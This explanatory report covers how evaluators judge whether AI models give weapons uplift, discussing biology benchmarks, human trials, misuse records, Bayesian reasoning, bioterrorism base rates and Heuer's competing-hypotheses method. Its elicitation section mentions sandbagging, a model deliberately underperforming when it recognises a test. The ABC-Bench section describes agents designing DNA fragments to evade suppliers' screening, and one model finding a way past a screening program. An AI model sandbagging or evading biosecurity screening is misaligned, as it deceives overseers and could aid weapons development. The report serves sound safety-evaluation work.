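# Interpreting ambiguous dual-use evidence when judging whether an AI model gives weapons uplift

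## What is weapons uplift, and why is the evidence for it ambiguous?

Weapons uplift is the extra ability to make or use a weapon that a person gets from an AI model, compared with what they could do using other tools. The term covers biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and many writers extend it to cyberattacks. AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon test their models for uplift before release. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and outside groups such as SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, also run these tests. If the results suggest uplift, a company may add filters, restrict who can use the model, or hold it back.

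The tests rarely give a clear answer, because much of biology, chemistry and computer security is dual-use, meaning that people can use the same knowledge to help or to harm. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a paper on AI systems that carry out research, notes that a system that can identify a harmful biological mechanism may also be able to identify a therapy. Similarly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that an AI system that quickly finds flaws in software helps both attackers who want to exploit them and defenders who want to patch them first. So when a model does well at such work, the result fits both a harmless explanation and a dangerous one, and somebody has to judge between them.

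### Compared with what?

Uplift is always a comparison. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, an Amazon study, define it as the increase in a non-expert's ability to plan or carry out misuse that comes from the model "relative to public tools alone". (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, turn the same idea into a ratio:

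U = (performance of people with the model) ÷ (performance of people without it)

Suppose that 10 of 100 volunteers finish a task with a search engine, and 30 of another 100 finish it with a search engine and the model. Then U, the ratio of the two success rates, is 3. The ratio is easy to read, but it discards scale, since a rise from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100 also gives 3. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning that the model has made a new kind of attacker possible, but in a small trial, a zero in the comparison group may be due to chance.

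The uplift a trial measures depends partly on its baseline. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for dangerous abilities, compares a person using the model with a person who has the tools available in 2021. Anthropic and Amazon have compared model users with people who have today's internet. But many ordinary websites and search engines now have AI built in, so a group with "only the internet" may also get some help from AI, which shrinks the measured difference. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* lists this problem among the things a trial has to get right. A 2021 baseline would avoid it, but no trial can give participants the internet of 2021.

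Uplift is easy to confuse with a model's raw ability. A model may explain a subject very well and still add little, because public sources already explain it well enough. Gupta and colleagues found that plans people wrote with the model sometimes earned ratings on a par with expert instruction, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons.

Uplift also does not depend on the user's intent. Help that saves a vaccine researcher a month of work would save an attacker a month too, so we can't tell from the size of the saving which of them is using the model.

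The overall risk of an attack also depends on how many people want to attack, whether they can get equipment and regulated materials, how long they persist, and how good the defences are. A trained specialist with bad intentions may need no help, so the risk can be high even when a model gives no uplift. A model could also double the skill of a thousand students who would never hurt anyone, without raising the risk of an attack.

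### The evaluator's vocabulary

Any claim about uplift depends on a threat model, which states who might cause harm, with what skills and resources, and by what broad route. The threat might be a lone attacker with a little college biology who wants to copy a known disease agent, or a state laboratory full of trained virologists. An AI system that would greatly improve the lone attacker's chances might barely help the laboratory.

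Novice uplift goes to people without relevant training, as when a model talks a beginner through a textbook technique. Expert uplift goes to people who already have that training, as when a model takes over a virologist's data analysis. In practice, "novice" can include people with some scientific background. For the biological part of their study, Gupta and colleagues sought people who had passed at least one college course in microbiology or a related life science but had not finished a degree in the field. OpenAI counts anyone with "a basic relevant technical background" as a novice. Findings about novices therefore mostly describe people with some scientific background and may not apply to the general public.

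Developers write such distinctions into capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating known threats. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework, so these wordings may change.

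The task that would show whether a model has reached a threshold is usually one that nobody should perform. Testers therefore use a proxy task, which is a safer task that they assume needs similar skills. For example, growing harmless bacteria can stand in for growing dangerous ones. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a current example, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three benign organisms in a simulated laboratory.

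A simulation leaves out tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and struggle to put into words. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) mentions the subtle visual cues that go with the timing of a reaction. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, compare written instructions to a recipe book, which cannot by itself turn a reader into a great chef. There is still dispute about how high a barrier this is, which matters because if tacit knowledge stops nearly all beginners, improving the written advice they get changes little.

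A model may also be able to do more than it has shown in tests. Testers try to bring out its full ability, a process called elicitation, for instance by giving it web search, training it further on specialist material, or switching off the safeguards that make it refuse. Weak elicitation can make a model look safer than it is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside groups have reportedly drawn more hacking ability from some models than pre-release tests had found. A model may even underperform on purpose when it recognises a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

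Evaluators can rule a capability out by showing that the model lacks it, or rule it in by showing that the model has it, but the evidence often does neither. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it ruled the capability in, citing further evidence and additional tests. The August statement meant only that OpenAI did not yet know, so it did not justify concluding that Astra had the capability, even though OpenAI later reached that conclusion.

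Developers often add safeguards before they know whether a model gives uplift. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it switched on stronger protections because, it said, it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic scientific training. This is close to a worst-case reading, which treats unclear evidence as if the most dangerous explanation consistent with it were true. The usual defence of such caution is that, as SecureBio argues, wrongly clearing a dangerous model does far more harm than wrongly suspecting a safe one. That is a good reason to install a filter, but it does not make the dangerous explanation more likely.

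### What evaluators have to go on

Apart from argument and expert opinion, evaluators hold three kinds of evidence: test scores, trials with human participants, and records of real use.

Test scores are the most plentiful evidence because they are cheap to produce. SecureBio estimates that developing a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a trial large enough to trust costs millions. Testers can then run the benchmark again on every new model. In December 2026, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) described a model that scored highly across its biology benchmarks without a distinct jump over earlier models. Such scores don't stay useful for long, because models start to do so well that the test no longer tells them apart, which is called benchmark saturation. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier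 AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many biology tasks are already uninformative, though a harder set still separates the models. Benchmarks also measure the model alone, so good scores don't show whether a novice would do any better with its help, as Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) is a review mainly about the gap between such measurements and an estimate of real danger.

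Trials with people measure uplift directly. Some test only planning. In one, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and specialists scored the plans much higher when participants had Claude than when they had only the internet. In other trials, participants do harmless laboratory work. Anthropic's 2024 pilot of this kind found no sign of uplift, but it had only eight participants and fairly basic tasks, so the result is weak evidence either way. Trials also take so long that newer models are often released before the results are available.

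Records of real use come from developers, who can see what people ask of their models. Anthropic, for example, has analysed 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity. Such records are more realistic than any laboratory study because the users and their purposes are real. But they contain only what the developer noticed, and they usually end where the physical work begins.

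Each kind of evidence leaves room for more than one explanation:

| Evidence | A typical finding | A harmless explanation | A dangerous explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | A model beats specialists on written laboratory questions | It has memorised answers from its training data | It can work out why a stranger's experiment failed, including an attacker's |
| Trials with people | Participants with the model write better plans | The plans read well but would still fail in practice | The model removes mistakes that would have stopped a real attempt |
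| Records of real use | A scientist conceals their location and asks for help with virus research | The scientist lives where the company offers no service and wants a good research tool | A weapons programme is using civilian research as cover |

How much such a finding should change anyone's judgment depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the finding if the dangerous explanation is true divided by its probability if the harmless one is true. The findings in the table could easily occur under either explanation.

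### Why more testing does not clear it up

Researchers can't test weapons uplift directly, because asking volunteers to build a weapon would be grossly unethical. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that even a study that comes close to this risks breaching national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. Researchers therefore have to use proxy tasks, which are useful only to the extent that performance on them predicts performance on the real task. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking this by testing whether results on the proxy predict results on other, similar tasks. They suggest an R² above 0.25 as one possible threshold, meaning that the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in performance. A proxy could meet that threshold and leave nearly three quarters of the variation unexplained, and researchers would still have to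 infer performance on the dangerous task from performance on the safe ones.

Evaluators of weapons uplift have little of the experience that eventually corrects a bad proxy in most fields. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) observes that biological misuse of AI, unlike fraud or cyberattacks, has not yet shown up in frequent real incidents. Evaluators therefore have no reliable base rate, which is an estimate of how common dangerous users are before any new evidence comes in.

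Even an actual attack might not settle the question of uplift. SecureBio expects the first offenders to be people who could almost have managed without AI, which would make it very hard to prove that the model's help was decisive. Investigators needed years to work through the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States and the attacks by the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, neither of which involved AI. Cybersecurity incidents are plentiful, but a rise in recorded attacks may come from AI or from defenders getting better at spotting them.

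Secrecy keeps outsiders from checking much of the existing evidence. Governments classify data on state programmes, and developers and researchers hold back results that might instruct an attacker. According to SecureBio, the case for keeping a test's contents private gets stronger as the test comes closer to a real threat, so independent scientists tend to be least able to examine the most relevant tests.

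Legitimate research can also look like preparation for harm. Scientists who study how a virus might become more dangerous, so that they can recognise the change early, do some of the same work as someone who wants to cause it. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, by Volz in the New York Times, reports that Anthropic could not tell whether it was seeing research or preparation for harm in the five biological cases it published in September 2026. Looking for open malice helps little, since a capable attacker has good reason to hide it.

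The people doing the work may not know its purpose. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed their work was basic science or defence, because nobody had told them the programme's overall goal. If they had used a chatbot, their requests would have looked like honest science, and their explanations of the work would have been sincere.

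## How much should one ambiguous finding change a judgement?

That depends on how likely the dangerous explanation seemed beforehand, and on how much better it predicts the finding than the harmless explanation does. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, combines the two. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A 20% chance, for example, is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The rule is:

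posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on the dangerous explanation before the evaluator sees the finding, and ideally they come from a base rate. The likelihood ratio is the finding's probability under the dangerous explanation divided by its probability under the harmless one. The posterior odds are the odds on the dangerous explanation after the evaluator takes the finding into account. Dividing odds by one plus the odds gives a probability, so odds of 0.25 become 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 20%.

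A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged. A finding that is equally likely under both explanations has a ratio of 1, so it should not change the judgement, however alarming it looks. Suppose a model writes a fluent and accurate account of how a notorious disease spreads. The account may be unsettling because of its subject, which the evaluators chose before the test began, but any model trained on medical textbooks could write it, whether or not it gives uplift.

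### A test that rules out better than it rules in

In an example with invented numbers, evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a new model gives material uplift. They then run a biology test. A model that gives uplift has a 95% chance of scoring high on it, and a model that gives no uplift has a 70% chance, because many harmless models have extensive biology knowledge.

If the model scores high, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.36. The posterior odds are 0.25 × 1.36 = 0.34, which is a probability of about 25%. If the model scores low, the likelihood ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.30, or about 0.17. The posterior odds are then about 0.04, which is a probability of about 4%.

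Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would give uplift, and 190 of those would score high. So would 560 of the 800 harmless models. About a quarter of the 750 high scorers would therefore give uplift, compared with only 10 of the 250 low scorers. A low score is good evidence of safety because dangerous models rarely get one. A high score, which evaluators should expect three times out of four, is weak evidence of danger because most harmless models get one too.

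The same test leads to different conclusions from different starting points:

| Chance of uplift before the test | After a high score | After a low score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 1% |
| 20% | 25% | 4% |
| 50% | 58% | 14% |

Two evaluators who initially put the probability that a model gives weapons uplift at 5% and 50% will still disagree after seeing the same high score, even if both interpret it correctly. Because their disagreement comes from their priors, they would do better to discuss those than the test.

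How much a low score should reassure evaluators depends heavily on the assumption that a dangerous model would score low only 5% of the time. If weak elicitation or deliberate underperformance by the model raised that figure to 30%, a low score would be equally likely with and without uplift, and the evaluators' estimate of the probability of uplift would stay at its initial 20%.

Running more tests of textbook knowledge may add little evidence, because a model that passes one will probably pass the others whether or not it gives uplift. If five such tests were independent, five high scores, each with a ratio of 1.36, would have a combined ratio of about 4.6 and raise the probability from 20% to about 54%. Because the tests overlap so much, the combined ratio stays near 1.36 and the probability near 25%. A trial with human participants would add more, because a model that knows the textbooks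 can still fail to help a beginner.

### Why most flagged users would be innocent

When evaluators look for dangerous users, the dangerous explanation starts out far less likely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one account in 100,000 is malicious, and that an automated detector catches 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

Among 10 million accounts, 100 are malicious, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 innocent ones. So just under 1% of the roughly 10,090 flagged accounts are malicious.

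This detector is far better than the biology test, with a likelihood ratio of 900 (0.90 ÷ 0.001). A flag makes malice about 900 times more likely, but malice was so unlikely to begin with that more than 99% of the flagged people have done nothing wrong. A flag therefore justifies a second look rather than an accusation. If a second check were just as accurate and made unrelated mistakes, it would flag 81 of the 90 flagged malicious accounts and about 10 of the flagged innocent ones, so an account flagged by both checks would be malicious about 89% of the time. But it is hard to find a second check whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's. A human reviewer who reads the same messages about virus research may misjudge them for the same reason the detector did.

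The result also depends heavily on the base rate. If only one account in 10 million were malicious, one in 11,000 accounts flagged by the same detector would be malicious. Evaluators have no reliable count of malicious users, so the nearest substitute is the historical record of people who tried to use such weapons.

### How often have non-state actors used biological weapons?

Violent groups and individuals acting independently of any state have rarely used biological weapons, and have killed few people with them. The fullest scholarly count comes from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. Its main database covers plots and attacks by such groups and individuals, most of them acting for ideological reasons. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, counts 593 events involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons between 1990 and 2024. About 22%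 involved a biological agent, and in about half of those the agent was a toxin, a poison that a living organism produces. Only 284 of the 593 events were attacks or attempted attacks, and 28 of those used a biological agent.

Since 2011, every biological attack in the database has used a toxin, which unlike a virus cannot spread from person to person. About 12 years without a pathogen attack is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. If an event has not happened, a statistical rule of thumb is that the upper limit on its yearly rate is three divided by the number of years observed. Here that limit is about one attack every four years. Starting the count just after the last pathogen attack also makes the record look better than it is.

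*A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) counts casualties up to 2020 using an earlier version of the database. It reports 19 deaths and 59 injuries from biological events, compared with 965 deaths from chemical ones.

Other counts differ because researchers differ on what to include. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral* finds 38 biological cases among more than 200,000 terrorist events from 1970 to 2019, or 0.02%, while *From pandemics to preparedness*, a review of biosecurity technology, gives 33 for the same years. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, a 2017 paper, cites estimates from 0.35 to 3.5 incidents a year and notes that many listed incidents are hoaxes or threats. For its own calculations, it assumes one incident a year, causing at most tens of deaths.

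All these figures are incomplete. START uses only public sources, so it over-represents countries with open courts and a free press, and its main database leaves out most purely criminal cases. Binder's team has begun a separate list of those cases. The first 71 entries, mostly from 2014 to 2023, include nine attacks with toxins.

### Do past attacks still count when the technology changes?

This record may be a poor base rate if an AI model can supply the skills that, as Binder concludes, would-be attackers mostly lacked. *From pandemics to preparedness* raises a similar worry about gene-editing tools and the growing availability of biological data. Tin and colleagues, who found that these events are rare, also warn that new technology could make such weapons easier to use.

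The objection is sound as far as capability goes, but the usual reply is that the record is still a basis for estimating intent. The number of attacks depends on how many people try and how many of them are able to succeed. A better chatbot could quickly change how many are able to succeed, but it has no obvious way of making many more people want to spread disease.

START's data allow a rough test of this reply because they include plots that never became attacks. In about 132 of the 593 events (22 per cent), or nearly four a year, somebody at least pursued a biological agent. Only 28 of these, fewer than one a year, ended in a biological attack. That is about a fifth of the biological plots, whereas about half of the chemical plots led to a chemical attack. Lack of skill is a plausible reason for the difference, but arrests and changes of plan would produce the same pattern.

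If AI removed every obstacle and the number of people trying stayed the same, biological attacks would rise from just under one a year to about four. That is a large increase, but far smaller than if everybody with access to a chatbot were a potential attacker. Deaths could rise much more steeply than attacks, because a more skilled attacker might move from toxins to something contagious. A long run of small attacks is weak evidence of how bad the worst one could be.

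The reply also assumes that intent stays fixed when capability changes, which may be wrong. Binder found 32 plots that the plotters themselves had abandoned, and at least 12 of them led to a plot with conventional weapons. People who give up on an unusual weapon because it is too difficult might return to it if it became easier. Binder thinks many successful bombers and gunmen may have considered such weapons first, though this is unproven. Small numbers of people can also change the rate abruptly. Three organisations account for the main surges in the wider record of chemical, biological and radiological attacks: Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and Islamic State from 2014 to 2017.

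Knowing what share of past plots failed for lack of expertise would settle the matter, since those are the plots AI could have helped succeed. We can't work out that share from the record. START's companion database of individual perpetrators lists 541 people, and the researchers could not establish even the education level of 393 of them.

On balance, the historical count is a reasonable starting point for estimating how many people will try, though the actual number could be much higher. It is a bad starting point for how many will succeed, which evaluators have to estimate from evidence about the models and the remaining obstacles.

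### Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses

Bayes' rule needs probabilities that evaluators often can't supply, and the simple form above compares only two explanations. Intelligence analysts have long had to reach judgements from incomplete and ambiguous information too. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles on this problem written for the CIA between 1978 and 1986. Its chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out a procedure that needs no numbers.

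Heuer's main worry was that analysts settle on the explanation they find most likely and then look for evidence that supports it. They usually find plenty, and don't notice that most of it fits the other explanations just as well. The procedure has eight steps:

1. List every reasonable explanation, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently.
2. List the evidence and arguments, including one's own assumptions and anything that ought to be there but is missing.
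3. Draw a grid with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, and mark whether each item is consistent with each explanation.
4. Reword the explanations where necessary, and remove evidence that does not help to tell them apart.
5. Judge each explanation mainly by the evidence against it.
6. Find the few items that drive the conclusion, and ask what would follow if they were wrong.
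7. Report how likely all the explanations are, including the ones that came second and third.
8. Say in advance what future observations would change the conclusion.

The third step matters most because it shows how well each piece of evidence separates one explanation from another, which Heuer calls diagnosticity. Heuer gives the example of a fever. A high temperature shows that a patient is ill, but so many illnesses cause fever that it does little to identify which one. For analysts who want numbers, Heuer suggests asking how probable each item of evidence would be if a given explanation were true. A likelihood ratio compares these probabilities between two explanations, so evidence with no diagnosticity has a ratio of 1.

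An invented grid for a biology model might look like this:

| Evidence | The model gives novices uplift | The model knows biology but adds little to public sources | The model has memorised the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score on a published test | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| High score on newly written questions | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Novices do no better with the model than with a search engine | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |

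The fourth step removes the published test, although that finding may have caused the alarm. No evidence counts against the middle explanation, so it ranks first. At the sixth step, a careful analyst would ask how many novices took part in the trial. If there were only eight, "inconsistent" is too strong a rating for the result, and the case against uplift becomes very weak.

Heuer also distinguishes explanations that evidence has disproved from those that are only unproven. In 1998 American intelligence reported no indication that India would soon test nuclear weapons, and India then tested them. Heuer advises anyone about to write that there is "no evidence" of something to ask whether they could realistically expect to see any if it were true. Capable attackers hide their purpose, so a lack of openly malicious requests to a chatbot is very weak evidence that no such attackers are using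 it.

### Does the method improve judgements?

The experiments so far suggest that analysis of competing hypotheses helps people recognise useful evidence but does not help them reach the right answer. In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts either to use the method after half a day's training or to work however they liked. All of them judged which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, knowing each tribe's share of the population and how common each of 12 characteristics was in each tribe. Bayes' rule gave a 46% chance that he came from a tribe with 30% of the population, and a 31% chance that he came from the largest tribe.

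Nine of the 25 analysts using Heuer's method picked the right tribe, against eight of the 24 others who gave an answer. Only three of those using the method took account of the tribes' sizes, compared with 13 of the 25 in the other group. Neglecting base rates is a serious weakness when judging AI misuse, because malicious users are rare and the base rate should strongly affect the judgement. The neglect is unsurprising, since none of Heuer's eight steps involves looking for a base rate.

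Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, reported a further set of answers from the same 50 people. Analysts using the method rated the usefulness of each piece of evidence much better. Their ratings correlated at 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, against 0.17 in the other group. Yet their probability estimates were no more accurate. Their average error was slightly larger, though the difference could have been due to chance.

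Part of the problem may be how the method adds up scores. In the version these analysts learned, each item gets a score from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent), and only the negative scores count. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, one explanation scores +2 on four items and −2 on a fifth, while another scores 0, 0, +1, 0 and −1. The method ranks the second explanation higher, although almost nothing supports it. Bayes' rule would also count the evidence in favour.

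The tribe task was artificial, and it was unfair to Heuer's method because it gave the analysts all four explanations. Much of the method's appeal is that it makes people think of explanations they would otherwise have missed. Most of the analysts were also fairly new to the job. Dhami and colleagues reply that a method that fails on a tidy problem is unlikely to do better on a messy one, which is plausible, but they did not test it. Product on Purpose's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)*, a summary of research on the method, describes a 2025 trial that gives a different reason for caution. In that trial, 222 law students assessed an ambiguous homicide, and using the method made them more confident in their judgements of guilt without making them more accurate.

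Simple arithmetic helped the British analysts more than the training did. Their probabilities for the four tribes should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% with the method and 154% without it. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's figures to add up to 100%, the average error fell from 23 percentage points to 15. Averaging the adjusted figures of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9. Much of that last improvement came from individual errors cancelling out, since averaging random guesses reduced their error by a similar amount. But averaging also made the analysts' ranking of the four tribes by likelihood more accurate, which it did not do for the random guesses.

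## What does a high score on a biology test show?

A high score shows that a model can solve difficult written problems in biology, sometimes far better than specialists can, but not that someone using the model could do the laboratory work. The worked example gave figures for how often models that give uplift score high on its invented test and how often harmless models do. Nobody knows either figure for a real test, so evaluators have to make rough estimates from what the questions require and what they leave out.

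### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions, many with images, about practical problems in virology laboratories, such as working out why an experiment failed. The question writers aimed for problems that an internet search would not solve, often ones that require tacit knowledge. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, a critique from the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) consider the VCT much more informative about real danger than the other common public tests.

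Scores rose throughout 2026. In April, SecureBio measured 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which already beat every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for that model, which OpenAI released in June. GPT-6 Astra then reached about 58%, and in November SecureBio measured about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The expert baseline was 21.6%. The experts could use the internet and answered questions in their own specialties, so unfamiliar subject matter does not explain their low scores.

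The scoring explains part of the gap. Several options in a VCT question can be correct, and a test taker gets credit only for choosing exactly the right set. Suppose, for illustration, each question had five options and an expert judged each option correctly 75% of the time. If the mistakes were independent, the expert would get about 24% (0.75⁵) of the questions right, while a model that judged 90% of the options correctly would get about 59%. A moderate advantage in knowledge can therefore produce a score more than twice as high.

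Small differences between models' scores may also mean little. SecureBio tested four versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with the same underlying model but different safeguards, and their scores ranged from about 59% to 62%. The three-point gain over GPT-6 Astra is no bigger than that range, but the nine-point rise since April is, so it is more likely to reflect a real difference.

It now looks unlikely that the best models memorised the answers. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on an updated VCT that SecureBio designed to be harder to beat with shortcuts. SecureBio's scientists also gave GPT-5.5 a research aim and a set of samples, and the experiments it proposed largely matched those in a real follow-up study. This is only one example, but the model can't have learned the plan from the study's paper, which hadn't been published yet.

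The other harmless explanation is that the model knows the biology but a beginner would still fail with its help, and this is much harder to rule out. SecureBio left overtly hazardous material out of the VCT and focused on dual-use methods. Each question also describes a problem that somebody has already noticed. A beginner might not notice that anything had gone wrong, or might describe it badly, and then the model's skill at diagnosis would help little.

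### LAB-Bench and ProtocolQA

LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, is a broad set of multiple-choice questions that test whether a model would make a useful research assistant. Some involve reading figures, and others working with DNA sequences. AI developers have adopted parts of it to measure danger, though FutureHouse did not design it for that purpose.

In the part called ProtocolQA, the model has to find errors that the question writers inserted into published laboratory protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for experiments. Ho and Berg doubt that these errors resemble the mistakes people really make. They also point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol, in which case the model would give little uplift.

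By June 2025, when Ho and Berg were writing, models had largely saturated the parts of LAB-Bench that developers used most. OpenAI uses a version of ProtocolQA that requires written answers, and its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published in October, still includes it. GPT-5.3 Codex, an earlier OpenAI model from 2026, scored only 43.8% on this version, compared with an expert baseline of 54%. A model that does well on multiple-choice questions can therefore still do poorly when it has to write answers about the same material. Written answers are closer to real work, where a scientist troubleshooting a failed experiment has no list of options to choose from.

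The GPT-Rosalind-6 document also shows that tests with different purposes can measure similar skills. OpenAI lists medicinal chemistry and genomics under beneficial abilities, and virology troubleshooting under risk assessment. A model that reasons well about experiments would probably do well on both sets of tests.

Tests based on published material may also misrepresent ordinary laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* argues that the charts and images chosen for scientific papers may be too clear, whereas ordinary work includes failed experiments and conflicting observations. To address this, in November 2026 the company introduced BioBasicsBench, which uses raw data from 100 routine tasks.

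### ABC-Bench

Answering questions about an experiment is different from carrying out tasks. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* introduces the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark (ABC-Bench), which tests AI agents, models that can use software and work through many steps by themselves. In one task, the agent designs DNA fragments that can join into a chosen viral sequence. In another, it tries to design fragments that DNA suppliers' screening would miss. In the last, it writes code for a laboratory robot that handles liquids.

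ABC-Bench includes 175 hours of work by human experts for comparison. In April 2026, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5, like other leading models, did better than the median expert. It reasoned well about biology but sometimes made simple errors, such as indenting its code wrongly. A person with some programming experience could correct these in seconds, so the agent's score may understate what a person and a model could do together. But the benchmark's three tasks cover only a small part of a long project, and an agent could pass them all without anybody having obtained materials or grown a virus.

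Models can also earn the same score with methods of very different practical value. On a SecureBio test of DNA screening in mid-2026, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards set a record. It reliably found a known way past one commercial screening program, but SecureBio judged that the method would be inconvenient for a real attacker. Another model might find a far more practical method and earn the same score. In SecureBio's more recent results, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8% and GPT-6 Astra 72.8%, but we can't tell from these percentages alone which model would be more useful to an attacker.

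### Which questions still tell models apart?

An average score treats all questions alike, so it can hide where a model has improved. Item response theory, a method from the study of human exams, estimates the ability of each test taker together with the difficulty of each question. It also estimates discrimination, which is how sharply a question separates stronger test takers from weaker ones. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is:

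P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is its discrimination, and e is about 2.718. When ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. The table uses invented values to compare an older model (ability 2) with a newer one (ability 3).

| Question | Difficulty (b) | Discrimination (a) | Older model correct | Newer model correct |
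|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −1 | 1.5 | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| Hard and clearly written | 2.5 | 1.5 | 32% | 68% |
| Hard and badly written | 2.5 | 0.2 | 48% | 52% |

Only the hard, clearly written question separates the two models by much. If a test had 80 questions like the easy one and 20 like the hard, clear one, the older model would average about 86% and the newer one about 93%. That looks like a modest improvement, although the newer model is more than twice as likely to solve one of the hard questions.

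*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* analyzes the answers of 192 models to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. The researchers could predict a model's performance from only 1–3% of the questions. Most of the other questions must therefore repeat information evaluators already have, which is a good reason not to count each new high score as fresh evidence.

In August 2026, Ellison and colleagues at the research organisation RAND applied item response theory to dual-use biology benchmarks to learn what AI can do now that it could not do before. They found that many tasks no longer provide information, and that recent gains came mainly on difficult tasks "theorized to be relevant to real-world risks".

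This counts against the idea that newer models are only getting better at textbook questions. But part of the pattern is unavoidable, because once models answer nearly all the easy questions correctly, further gains have to come from the hard ones. The word "theorized" also matters, because experts' reasons for connecting these tasks with real danger don't show that models with higher scores give people more help. A model that had only become better at science in general would improve on the same tasks, so the gains should raise an evaluator's estimate of the danger only moderately.

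### Can agents use specialised biological software?

*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, tested agents on software that scientists use for tasks such as designing proteins. These programs normally require expertise, so an agent that could run them for a beginner would lower that barrier.

The researchers first asked seven models to choose suitable programs. When a question described a function, such as designing a protein, many scored about 80%, whether they picked from a list or wrote their own answer. All seven did worse when the question described a realistic project and they had to work out which kind of program it needed. Some models often refused these questions, but refusals don't explain the whole drop, because models that answered nearly everything also did worse.

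The researchers then had agents use two programs, one that designs proteins and one that predicts how viral proteins might change to escape immunity. The agents had to navigate the code, recognise what information each program needed, and carry out basic operations. They managed to run both programs, but most could not do so consistently, and their reliability depended on the protein. Many failures came from mishandling data or from difficulty working without supervision. A knowledge test that covered only choosing the right program would not have revealed these problems.

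Lee and colleagues also varied the amount of biological detail in the instructions, to imitate users with different levels of knowledge. More detail did not reliably help, and on one task with a viral protein many models appeared to do worse with it. The researchers think the extra information on that task probably did not address the mistakes the agents were making. The result may not mean that an expert would get no more out of an agent than a beginner would, because an expert who could watch the agent fail might give it much better advice.

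They cautiously conclude that agents may help people without expertise, since agents can handle many of the early steps in using such software, and that researchers should test the agents' design abilities more closely. No beginners took part, so the study measured what agents can do but not how much they help anyone.

### Are these tests worth running?

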